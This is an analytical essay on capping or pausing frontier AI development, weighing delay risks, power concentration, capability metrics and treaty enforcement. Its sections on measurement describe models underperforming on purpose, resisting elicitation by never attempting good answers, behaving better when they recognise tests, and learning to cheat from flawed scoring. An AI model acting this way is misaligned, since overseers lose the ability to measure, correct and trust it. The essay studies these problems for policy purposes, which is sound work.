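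Someone who cares equally about the survival of people now alive and of humanity as a whole could average Carlsmith's two rates, and would want the AI risk to fall by roughly 0.4 points a year. Someone who gives humanity's future nine times as much weight would accept a fall of less than 0.2 points. Carlsmith thinks that ignoring future people here would be a glaring moral omission. He also doubts that Bostrom's model describes what people now alive want, because it implies that they should be obsessed with surviving until superintelligence arrives, and very few are.

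In the worked example, research adds about 1.1 points a year. To make delay worthwhile for people now alive, it would have to add about 2.1 points a year at Bostrom's death rate, or 0.6 at Carlsmith's, so they benefit from delay only at Carlsmith's rate. The next table gives the chance of reaching a safe superintelligence under three policies. The first two rows are for an average person alive today, and the third is for humanity.

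| Yearly risk while waiting | Build now with known methods | Ten-year cap, then build | Wait until researchers find a sufficient method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 85% | 72% | 76% |
| 0.75% | 85% | 86% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 85% | 92% | 98% |

At Carlsmith's death rate, a fixed ten-year cap is barely better for people now alive than no cap. A rule that ends when researchers succeed does better in every row, because it adds no delay after a success and never forces developers to use a bad method. This favors conditional permission, though the calculation assumes that nobody breaks the rule and that assessors can recognize a sufficient method.

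The harm from waiting can rise or fall during a pause. If existing AI helps doctors cut death rates, a longer pause is easier to justify. If it helps terrorists make biological weapons, the background risk could be well above 0.1% a year. At 0.5% a year, under the assumptions in the last row of the earlier table, developers could go ahead at a risk of about 4.5% instead of 0.9%. This is consistent with *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), in which Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

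By the same reasoning, Carlsmith criticizes the strictest supporters of a ban, who would keep restrictions in place over a risk of 1% or less, or until someone had formally proved that going further was safe. Once the AI risk stops falling faster than other dangers accumulate, waiting longer makes humanity less safe. But Carlsmith is harder on opponents who admit that AI might kill everyone without a slowdown and still reject one, saying that in those scenarios "our plan is to die".

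### Whether limits concentrate power

These models assume that governments can start and stop a pause at will, without side effects. Carlsmith's greatest worry about real limits is that they could give too much power to too few people.

Domestic regulation carries less risk of concentrating control over AI. The Federal Aviation Administration can ground airplanes without building them, and several manufacturers compete under its rules. An AI regulator could similarly judge safety cases without controlling any AI. Rival countries have no neutral regulator to do this. If the United States submitted a safety case to an international body, it would worry that Chinese staff might pass its secrets home. Countries could get around this problem by merging all frontier work into a joint project, or one country could become strong enough to impose rules on the rest. Either would leave very few people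 in control of the most capable AI.

Enforcing limits on AI development would give governments new powers. Inspectors can count chips without watching many people, but research on algorithms needs little equipment, so detecting it would require watching more people. Carlsmith calls the surveillance needed to rule out secret research "extremely scary". Bostrom fears that an enforcement system could push the world toward totalitarianism. He also fears that a national pause with a military exemption would move AI into secret programs and make coups easier.

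A pause might also become permanent without anyone choosing it. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Most of the officials deciding when to resume would be neither very old nor very ill, so each new group could have good personal reasons to wait a little longer.

Unrestrained development concentrates power too. The first company to automate its research could keep a growing lead for itself. IFP lists this among the main dangers of automation and warns that such a company might gain great economic power, or an advantage in hacking and persuasion. Carlsmith says more time could help countries adapt their checks and balances to AI. Even a government that doubts the alignment problem might therefore join a pause to stop a rival from using AI to gain military supremacy.

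Whether a limit makes matters worse depends largely on its design. A cap that applies to everyone gives inspectors more power but keeps everyone from building a superintelligence, whereas a joint project allowed to exceed the cap gives its managers a much more dangerous kind of power. Supporters of limits who fear tyranny therefore have a reason to prefer the universal cap, even though the joint project might learn more about alignment. Governments could also divide oversight among independent bodies whose powers expire unless legislatures renew them, although those powers could then lapse too early, as Finke's five-year agreement could.

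### Progress that builds up during a pause

Finally, progress might build up during a pause and arrive all at once when it ends. Society would then face much more capable systems without having got used to the stages in between. Plan A's threat to destroy both sides' chips is meant to prevent such a buildup of hardware, but better algorithms can build up too. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly warn that relying on restrictions instead of resilience will make the damage greater "when the dam eventually breaks".

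Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that rate held through a five-year pause, the computing power needed would fall by a factor of about 180, and a company that resumed with the same chips could train a model as if it had 180 times as many. A pause might slow this progress, because researchers need computing power for their experiments. If the halving time doubled to 16 months, the factor would be about 13.

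How much unused potential builds up during a pause depends on the kind of cap. Under a fixed limit on training compute, companies can use better algorithms straight away, so AI keeps improving and the buildup is mainly unused hardware. If regulators lower the limit each year to hold capability steady, the gains from better algorithms build up as well. The stricter cap is therefore safer while it lasts but more dangerous if it suddenly fails. This is another argument for MIRI's restrictions on research and chipmaking, which would reduce the buildup instead of only preventing its use.

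Governments can also end a pause in stages. Carlsmith would prefer a series of steps, each with its own safety standard, to a single pause followed by a return to racing. Regulators could then raise the limit gradually and stop again if a new model behaved badly. That would work after an orderly decision to resume, but not if the agreement broke down and every country rushed to use what it had saved.

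The objection that progress would build up during a pause and arrive all at once afterward is weaker if development would be just as abrupt without a pause. If automated research compresses years of progress into months, society would face a sudden jump anyway, with less alignment research done beforehand. People who expect AI to improve gradually have more reason to fear that a pause would cause a jump that would not otherwise happen.

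## Whether capability can be measured well enough to cap

A ten-year limit, a limit that falls every year and a staged return to development all require regulators to know how capable a model is, or to measure something that tracks it. Training compute is the usual proxy. Lawmakers could also look at how companies use their chips after training, test scores, particular dangerous abilities, or how much AI research is done by AI systems.

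### Training compute

Inspectors can estimate the operations in a training run from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran, then check the estimate against the company's logs and electricity use. They can do this without understanding the model, but they need a rule about what to count, because experiments and producing artificial training data also use compute and improve the model. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research for this reason, but thinks the total for a single run has become a poor guide to capability.

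Algorithmic progress is the main reason. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a fixed limit *C* permits a model that would have taken *C* × *g*^*t* when the limit began. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put it at about sixfold, after placing models on a common scale using only their test scores. For a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the two rates give:

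| Years after the limit begins | Equivalent in today's compute, threefold gain | Equivalent in today's compute, sixfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 7.8 × 10^27 |
| 10 | 5.9 × 10^28 | 6.0 × 10^31 |

The limit would permit the equivalent of today's 10^26 FLOP models after a little over four years at the threefold rate, or about two and a half years at the sixfold rate.

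The table may overstate the erosion, since some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example in which one design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and 4 at 10^25. Developers under a low cap would get only the smaller gain, but they would also have more reason to look for ideas that work at small scale.

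Progress in 2026 may also have been faster than either estimate. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined how well 13 OpenAI models predicted code they had not seen in training. The models' log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Larger training runs could explain some of the change, but Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress in AI to better algorithms.

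### Laws triggered at 10^26 operations

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to define frontier models. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models used less than that, even counting reinforcement learning. This suggests that the laws miss some of the most capable models in the world, though a commenter on backslashN's post thought that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, had probably exceeded the threshold.

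McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 FLOP threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Kaplan expects the problem to get worse because, as AI makes researchers more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding that threshold in any one run.

Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. McCandlish thinks this would affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do. Lowering the threshold tenfold offsets only about two years of algorithmic progress if efficiency improves threefold a year, or 15 months if it improves sixfold. Legislators would have to keep revising the figure or let a regulator do it.

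The disclosure also creates a problem for Plan A, as backslashN points out. Plan A treats publishing algorithms as safe because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to use them. About 10,000 H100 chips running at full speed would reach 10^26 FLOP in four months, and inspectors could probably find a site that size. But if algorithms became six times more efficient each year, after three years fewer than 50 chips could train an equally capable model in the same time.

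### Computation after training

A training limit also doesn't count the computation a model uses after training. The model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, make many attempts and choose the best, or run as several copies that work together. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were basing their laws on the scale of pretraining just as companies were turning to this kind of reasoning.

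Answering a problem takes little computation compared with a training run. A model needs roughly two operations per weight for each fragment of text it produces, so a model with 100 billion weights needs about 2 × 10^15 operations to write 10,000 fragments of reasoning. It could do this for 500 million problems before using 10^24 operations. A company could therefore make a model think a hundred times longer about an important problem without approaching the amounts of computation that training limits cover.

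Governments could instead regulate what companies use their chips for. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a system in which a company logs every job with its chip-hours, user, model and data, and classifies it as capabilities research or something else. In the paper's example, capabilities research takes 66% of a company's compute without pacing and 20% with it. Dean and Larsen think companies could cheat the basic version, but that extra checks could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, the error is tolerable with an allowance of 20%, but it would more than double the 5% allowance in AI Futures Project's example.

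This kind of rule only loosely controls how fast capability grows. The same 20% allows more research each time a company buys chips, and better algorithms make each chip-hour more productive.

### Pretraining loss

Perplexity, the measure Pachocki proposed, avoids part of this problem. Its logarithm, the pretraining loss, reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity falls to about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. An unreleased OpenAI model was at 0.732 in November. At this year's rate, OpenAI would enter that range in about two and a half months and leave it some six weeks later, so there is little time to agree on a limit.

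Loss misses everything a model learns in reinforcement learning. The following figures, from 机器之心's report, use Anthropic's own index of general capability:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's figures show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later.

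Companies could also make their loss look worse than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is very capable but never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to a letter that does occur. An auditor would notice that trick, but might not be able to tell whether a company had chosen a new training objective in good faith. Kaplan points out that a company loses almost nothing by making such changes, since customers don't pay for low loss.

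Comparing companies is difficult too. Davidmanheim explains that Anthropic's models split text into more fragments per word than OpenAI's do, which makes each fragment easier to predict. Regulators could correct for this by measuring loss per character. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could assemble a shared test set fairly easily.

Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which might be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a flaw in the scoring of just one can teach a model to cheat. The company also compared four models that had gone through the same later training, and their misbehavior scores in an automated audit fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2.

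That is weak evidence, as Kaplan accepts, because Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognizing tests and may have behaved better for that reason. Stronger pretraining can also make models harder to monitor, since OpenAI has found that as loss falls, they can do more without writing down their reasoning.

Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a limit on loss as a start. But they think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for companies to turn them into a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone. That system could help build smarter systems without breaking the limit.

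### Test scores

Regulators could avoid these proxies by testing what finished models can do, but any single test soon becomes useless as models improve. On MMLU, a well-known set of exam questions, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Errors in the questions make scores much above 93% nearly impossible, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, and companies have stopped reporting the results.

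The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which builds on the work of Ho and colleagues, combines many tests. It treats a model's expected score on a test as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Software chooses the values that best fit all the known scores. As old tests become too easy, researchers can add harder ones, and the models that have taken both connect them.

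Unlike loss, a capability index such as the ECI reflects the effects of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, with the change coming around when companies began building reasoning models.

The index's scale is arbitrary, so a rise from 150 to 160 may not add as much danger as one from 170 to 180. Different versions of the index also disagree. Anthropic's version uses hundreds of tests, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's, according to a third-party summary called *Epoch AI*. Anthropic also tested its own models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's in their publicly available form. A government would need its own private tests and a fixed procedure, or companies would dispute scores near the limit.

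### Gains that come after a test

A test shows what a model did with particular instructions and tools. The same model may later do more if someone trains it a little further, gives it a web browser or writes better software to organize its work. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, argues that such improvements make current results hard to interpret and future ones hard to predict. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* gives separate forecasts for agents with basic tools and prompts and for agents with carefully optimized ones.

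A test score is therefore a minimum estimate of what a model can do. Regulators could ask skilled testers to get the best performance they can from the model and then set the limit some way below the dangerous level. For models whose weights are public, regulators would also have to allow for years of improvements by other people.

### Models that underperform on purpose

A company might train a model to do badly on the tests, or a model might do badly on its own if it recognizes a test and has a reason to score low. Kaplan thinks companies are less likely to manipulate a capability index than to manipulate loss, because they would have to sell a worse product or lie about a good one, and auditors are more likely to catch a lie.

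That argument is weaker for models a company uses only internally, because no customer sees a low score. Those models are also the most likely to speed up AI research.

AI Futures Project suggests further training on the tested tasks as a check. This works because a model that already has a skill needs only a few examples to show it, while a model without the skill improves slowly. But a model that understood the check might resist. If auditors used reinforcement learning, the model could avoid ever trying a good answer, so the grader would have nothing to reward. Auditors can get around this by training the model on correct answers, but only for problems that people can already solve, so the check gets weaker as models overtake human experts.

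### Testing a model that already exists

Nobody can test a model before training it, so under a cap on test scores, a company may find out that it has broken the law only after building the forbidden model. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment, which makes a test just before release too late for some risks.

Regulators could require tests throughout training and order a stop at some margin below the cap. The margin would have to exceed the largest jump between one test and the next. Anthropic's internal models scored 175.8 on its index in August 2026, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November, so a 5-point margin would have been too small for the September model if nobody had tested it during training. Larger jumps are possible. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that Claude Mythos Preview represented more than eight months of progress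 in two months.

Loss could serve as an early warning. Kaplan recommends it for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, though it can't forecast what reinforcement learning will add.

### Particular dangerous abilities

Lawmakers may care less about general capability than about whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one kind of test for the biological risk. Novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model and some without, and the testers compare how often each group succeeds.

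Trials that compare novices working with and without a model bear directly on harm, so a cap based on their results is easier to justify in law than one based on a score of 180 on an index. But these trials are slow and expensive. If 10% of novices succeed without the model and 20% with it, testers need about 200 people in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference. The trials also can't safely measure the ability to overpower humanity, which matters most for superintelligence.

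### AI's share of AI research

Anthropic proposed in September that companies measure the share of their AI research that AI carries out, because automated research could make capabilities rise very quickly. Lorica (2026) argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that this share and people's ability to monitor AI deserve at least as much attention as model performance.

The measure is least precise when AI does nearly all the work, which is when precision matters most. Suppose AI does a share *s* of the work almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, one task after another. Research then goes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast as it would without AI: 10 times at a share of 90%, 50 times at 98% and 100 times at 99%. An error of one percentage point can therefore double the estimated speed near the top of the range, though it hardly changes the estimate at 50%.

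Measuring the share of work done by AI also requires judgment, because AI might write nearly all of a company's code while people still choose every experiment. Anthropic said that the advances behind Mythos Preview came from human research. Its evidence was interviews with the people involved, and it called this "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly".

Outsiders with good access have also struggled. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reported that much of the evidence METR's staff saw had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found informative, to avoid helping competitors. A regulator could see such evidence in confidence, but the public would have to trust the regulator's conclusions.

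### Repairing the measures

The simplest fix for a compute limit is to lower it as algorithms improve. To hold capability constant for ten years, a 10^24 limit would have to fall to 1.7 × 10^19 at the threefold annual rate, an amount of compute that a single H100 at full speed reaches in less than five hours. At the sixfold rate, the limit would fall to 1.7 × 10^16, which the same chip reaches in about 17 seconds. Davidson's point about small training runs suggests that progress would slow before then, but nobody knows by how much.

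Regulators could also misjudge how fast algorithms improve. If they cut the compute limit to a third of its previous level each year while algorithms became six times as efficient, the effective compute of the permitted models would double every year and be 32 times as high after five years.

Limits on research aim to slow the yearly gain that loosens a fixed limit. If they cut that gain from threefold to 1.5-fold, the fixed limit would loosen by a factor of 58 over ten years instead of 59,000. Scher and colleagues would enforce limits on research partly through interviews and whistleblowers, but inspectors would find it hard to tell a 1.5-fold yearly gain from a 2-fold one. At 2-fold, the fixed limit would loosen by a factor of about 1,000 over the same ten years.

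Under Anthropic's December proposal, companies would keep loss as an early warning and add a general capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up research and how involved people remain in it. Evaluators working inside the companies would test unreleased models. To give them time, companies would wait before using a new model to assist with capabilities research.

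A rule that applied whenever any one measure crossed its limit would be hard to evade. If each of three measures had a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model, and their errors were independent, all three would miss it less than 1% of the time. In practice the errors would overlap, since a model that recognizes one test probably recognizes others. False alarms would also add up. If each measure wrongly flagged 10% of harmless models, again with independent errors, the three together would flag about 27%.

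These measures are probably good enough for a cap lasting two or three years. Regulators could set a compute limit with a wide margin, lower it every few months, and use tests to catch models that were stronger than expected. A cap lasting decades would depend much more on controlling research, and research is the hardest of these to measure.

### Whether method rules are easier to measure

An auditor can check whether a company ran a monitor on every agent or had outsiders test a model before release. Those facts are easier to establish than a model's capability, and algorithmic progress doesn't make them harder to check. But most method rules for frontier AI still need a threshold to decide which companies or models they cover, so they share the weakness of training compute as a measure of capability. The Claude models below California's threshold aren't covered by its rules on documenting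 safety practices, and the same threshold would have triggered any stricter duties.

Auditors would find it much harder to check whether a required alignment method works than to check whether a model has a forbidden capability. Fable 5.2's low misbehavior score might mean that Anthropic's alignment training succeeded or that the model detected that it was being tested. Capability tests are easier to interpret in one respect. If a model breaks into a secure server, a regulator enforcing a cap can act on that single demonstration. A regulator that wants proof of alignment has to rule out bad behavior in situations it cannot list, because a model that behaves well in a thousand tests may still behave badly in a situation nobody tried. Larsen and colleagues consider even perplexity harder to manipulate than a requirement to write a viable safety case.

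## Whether a limit would hold among rival companies and states

Even if regulators could measure capability perfectly, companies and governments would still have to obey the limit. People often describe AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. In that case, a limit would last only as long as somebody could punish cheating. Carlsmith thinks the situation may be more hopeful, because superintelligence could kill everyone, including the people of the country that wins the race.

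### When holding back is in a country's own interest

Carlsmith gives an example with two countries. Each believes that if it builds superintelligence first, there is a 50% chance of human extinction and a 50% chance that it will lead the world. If its rival builds first, it expects a 60% chance of extinction and a 40% chance that the rival will lead the world. If neither rushes, the chance of extinction is only 10%, and if humanity survives, the outcome for each country is somewhere between leading the world and being led by its rival.

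A country that expects its rival to rush should rush too, since winning brings a lower risk and a better outcome. But if it expects its rival to hold back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction in exchange for more power if people survive. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together and must each choose between relying on the other and chasing a hare alone.

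How much trust this takes depends on what each country wants. Suppose a country values extinction at 0, a world it leads at 1, a world its rival leads at 0.5 and a shared world at 0.75. Suppose also that if both rush, each has an even chance of finishing first. The expected values for that country are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0.90 × 0.75 = 0.675 | 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20 |
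| Rush | 0.50 × 1 = 0.50 | Average of 0.50 and 0.20 = 0.35 |

Each country does best by doing what the other does. With these values, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than about a 46% chance that its rival will hold back too. Inspections lower this threshold. If inspectors would detect a rush 80% of the time, early enough for the other country to join the race on equal terms, the threshold falls to 15%.

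A government that assumes its rival will cheat therefore has a reason to cheat first, so the expectation can be self-fulfilling. This is why Carlsmith warns against treating cooperation as hopeless. The incentives could favor restraint even more than they do in a stag hunt. If two rushed projects might fail for different reasons, joining a race adds to the danger, so a country might do best to hold back even while its rival rushes.

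A limit would be less likely to hold if a country valued a world led by its rival less than a ninth as much as one it led itself. That country would do better to rush even if its rival held back, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma again.

Disbelief in the danger has the same effect. Suppose a government thinks the risk from building first is 10% instead of 50%, and scales the other two risks down in proportion. Rushing alone is worth 0.90 to it, mutual restraint about 0.74, and an even race 0.67. Because it still prefers mutual restraint to an even race, an agreement could hold if inspectors caught at least 72% of attempts to cheat and the other side responded by racing. But if the government thought it had an 80% chance of winning the race, racing would be worth about 0.81 and the government would refuse to sign.

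Scher and colleagues claim that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to motivate an agreement. It would be enough for a government that considered extinction far worse than losing to its rival. For example, a government that valued a rival-led world at 0.9 instead of 0.5 would hold back at a 10% risk without any inspections, provided it expected its rival to do the same. Governments therefore need to agree roughly on how dangerous superintelligence is, and the leading country is likely to be the hardest to persuade.

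### Rules inside one country

Companies have similar incentives, but a government can change them. A company acting alone can slow down only until its rivals catch up, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", and the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A law that binds all of them removes the competitive disadvantage of being careful. Carlsmith sees this as an ordinary job for a government. He is fairly optimistic about enforcement, since governments already outlaw some research, such as work on chemical and biological weapons, and serious enforcement usually deters people.

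AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require companies to slow down today with little preparation, although some measures may need approval from Congress. An agency with the power to compel audits might also need that approval. One option the group mentions is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defense. Presidents have mostly used the law to increase production, so an order to stop training would probably be challenged in court.

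The current administration has shown little interest in such powers. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that set up a voluntary system for companies to share models with federal evaluators. The order cannot be read to authorize mandatory licensing or approval before release. The president had withdrawn a more ambitious draft. In December 2025, he issued an order meant to override state AI laws.

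Opponents of domestic limits say that China would overtake the United States. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese models are 4 to 8 months behind but would take about a year to catch up, because Chinese developers use American algorithms and train their own models on the outputs of American models, a technique called distillation. If American companies stopped improving their models, Chinese developers would have less to copy.

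American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined foreign government. If they race to build a superhuman system, China might steal it almost immediately. The AI Futures Project therefore thinks slowing down while improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most. China might also choose to regulate for its own safety, and if it didn't, American companies could speed up again before they fell behind.

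A domestic limit could buy time this way, but probably not the ten years in the worked example. According to Scher and colleagues, even a limit adopted by both the United States and China would last only a couple of years before developers in another country caught up, unless it was also enforced elsewhere.

### Finding and watching the chips

A few companies make the most advanced AI chips and the machines needed to manufacture them, notably TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands. Inspectors could record each new chip as it leaves the factory and follow it to a data center.

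Chips already in use are harder to track. Scher and colleagues would combine sales records, mandatory reporting, electricity use, informants, intelligence work and surprise inspections. They argue that old chips would still matter even if they soon became a small share of the world's total, because the danger depends on how many unmonitored chips someone has. They also don't want to rely on owners to declare their chips voluntarily, since the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding some.

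Inspectors at a declared site can count the chips, measure the power they draw and watch the connections between them. The inspectors would first need to tell whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Scher and colleagues expect this to require continuous physical access at first, and expect tamper-resistant devices on the chips to replace some inspections later. Software checks over the internet aren't enough if inspectors don't know where the chips are, because an owner could refuse to install the software.

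Checks on whether a limit is being followed have to be stronger between countries than within one. AI Futures Project thinks auditors with the same access as an employee could enforce a domestic rule, since a company is unlikely to tamper physically with its own data centers. A government could tamper with them, or compromise the supply of monitoring equipment. The United States and China would also have to agree on who the inspectors were.

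### Hidden projects

Inspectors who can find large data centers might still miss a small one, and better algorithms make a small one more useful each year. Suppose the leading developers stop and a hidden project continues with a fraction f of their computing power. If the computation needed for a given result halves at a steady rate, the project catches up after log₂(1/f) halvings, which is about 3.3 for a project with a tenth of their computing power and 6.6 for one with a hundredth.

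Carlsmith uses an estimate of eight months per halving, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months:

| Time for the computation needed to halve | Catch-up time with a tenth of the computing power | Catch-up time with a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 1.4 years | 2.8 years |
| 8 months | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| 14 months | 3.9 years | 7.8 years |

A hundredth of a 10,000-chip cluster, or 100 chips, would draw roughly 100 kilowatts. Many supermarkets use more than that, so electricity records alone would not be enough to detect the chips.

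The table probably makes hidden projects look faster than they would be. A hidden project would have little computing power for experiments and few colleagues to learn from. Even if it caught up with the models that everyone had judged safe enough to keep running, it would not yet have built superintelligence. But AI systems that do research could speed up progress on algorithms, and a government-backed project could steal ideas from abroad.

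Research is harder to check than hardware because it leaves little to count. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. They estimate that at most tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They would also look for indirect evidence, such as an unfamiliar algorithm in an approved training run, which would suggest forbidden research.

Carlsmith doubts that rival governments could reassure each other about research on algorithms. The United States might become confident that China was not building new data centers without knowing whether a secret team was working on algorithms. Each government might then continue such research in secret because it assumed the other was doing so, even if both thought it dangerous. That suspicion could end the agreement on chips as well.

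Even so, Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident for at least a few years that nobody was building a system capable of ending the world, though staying confident for decades would be much harder.

### Enforcement, up to force

Inspections can reveal cheating but can't stop a government that openly expels the inspectors. Scher and colleagues propose that member countries respond to such a government with diplomacy and economic sanctions, then with any other means they have to disrupt its AI project. Members would also deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement.

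If a country left the agreement, the time the others would have to respond would depend on how much AI hardware still existed. If the world had dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, that country might need a decade or more to rebuild. If the chips had stayed in monitored data centers, it could restart training quickly. Scher and colleagues accept the risk of a quick restart so that people can keep using existing AI.

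Carlsmith suggests that governments might deliberately put approved data centers where other countries could hit them with a cyberattack or military strike if cooperation broke down. Some researchers hope that the threat of sabotage would restrain every country even without a treaty, but Carlsmith considers such an arrangement dangerously unstable, partly because countries could build defenses against sabotage.

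Force is a more believable threat against a small country than against the United States or China, because a strike on either of them could start a nuclear war, one of the catastrophes that a limit should make less likely. To hold each other to a limit, the two would probably have to rely mainly on economic pressure and the threat to resume racing. The threat to resume racing works only against a government that fears the race.

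A coalition could also impose limits on a rival that had not agreed to them. In a 2024 essay, Amodei proposed that democracies gain a clear lead in AI and military strength, then offer to share the benefits with countries that supported them. This would not require the United States and China to trust each other, but the coalition would first have to win the race that a limit is meant to prevent.

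### Koonin's case against limits at the frontier

Steven Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution and a former US under secretary for science, thinks governments can regulate how people use AI but can't stop developers somewhere in the world from making it more capable.

One reason a limit might not hold is that compliance is hard to verify. Nuclear inspectors can look for enrichment plants and radioactive material. Biological weapons are harder to detect, although companies that make DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Koonin considers AI harder to monitor than either, because the methods are public, anyone can rent computing power, and a finished model is a file that people can copy in seconds. Training a model with 70 billion weights also looks the same from the outside as running a weather forecast.

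That example resembles the training runs inspectors could miss more than those the strictest proposals would forbid. Training such a model on 1.4 trillion fragments of text takes about 6 × 10^23 operations, which is below the threshold for MIRI's proposed ban, though its draft would require approval. Training a frontier model takes far more, and developers need thousands of specialized chips to do it in a reasonable time. Inspectors inside a data center can also learn much more than analysts can from satellite images. Koonin's argument gets stronger the longer a limit lasts, because better algorithms let developers train dangerous models on small clusters.

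Koonin argues that countries act out of self-interest and obey agreements only when doing so requires little sacrifice. Governments have repeatedly missed their targets for greenhouse gas emissions, and AI offers military advantages as well as economic ones. Democracies would comply openly while authoritarian governments could cheat in secret, so a limit would hold back the wrong countries.

Climate change differs from superintelligence because a country that pollutes gets the full benefit and suffers only a small part of the damage, while a country that causes human extinction also destroys itself. Koonin treats AI as a source of national power and says little about losing control of it. Obeying a limit could serve leaders' own interests if they came to fear losing control. Otherwise, Koonin is probably right that a limit would not hold.

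Finally, Koonin expects voters to reject restraint because AI helps doctors, farmers, teachers and many others, whereas few people lose anything when their country gives up nuclear weapons. This objection is stronger against stopping AI in general than against limiting the most capable systems, because under a limit people could keep using existing models and developers could build specialized ones. But a limit would still delay any benefits that only the forbidden systems could provide.

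Koonin also warns that an AI company could move abroad to escape regulation. Its staff could leave fairly easily, but the company would need new data centers, and the United States already controls exports of advanced chips. Publishing a model's weights would be an easier way to avoid regulation, which is a reason to apply any limit before training.

Koonin wants US companies to keep confidential records of capabilities, tests and incidents for a government body that could require fixes. Internationally, he favors narrow agreements on uses with little benefit, such as AI that designs biological weapons or attacks nuclear command systems. He also supports more public money for interpretability research, partly because a better understanding of models could make future limits easier to verify.

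In another Hoover paper that Koonin summarizes, Niall Ferguson draws the opposite conclusion from the history of the nuclear arms race. He thinks the AI race is dangerous enough to justify a rapid move toward arms control between the United States and China.

### What earlier arms treaties achieved

Koonin is right that countries have often broken arms agreements, but some limits on quantities have worked for years.

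| Agreement | What it limited | How countries checked | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers | No inspections | Lasted until Japan left in 1936, but navies raced to build cruisers |
| SALT I interim agreement (1972) | Number of long-range missile launchers | Satellites | The freeze largely held, but both sides put more warheads on each missile |
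| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Banned the weapons entirely | No inspections | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret program |
| START I (1991) | 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers on each side | Satellites and inspections | Both sides met the limits by 2001 |
| New START (2010) | 1,550 deployed warheads on each side | Satellites and inspections | Both sides met the limits by 2018, Russia suspended it in 2023, and it expired in 2026 |

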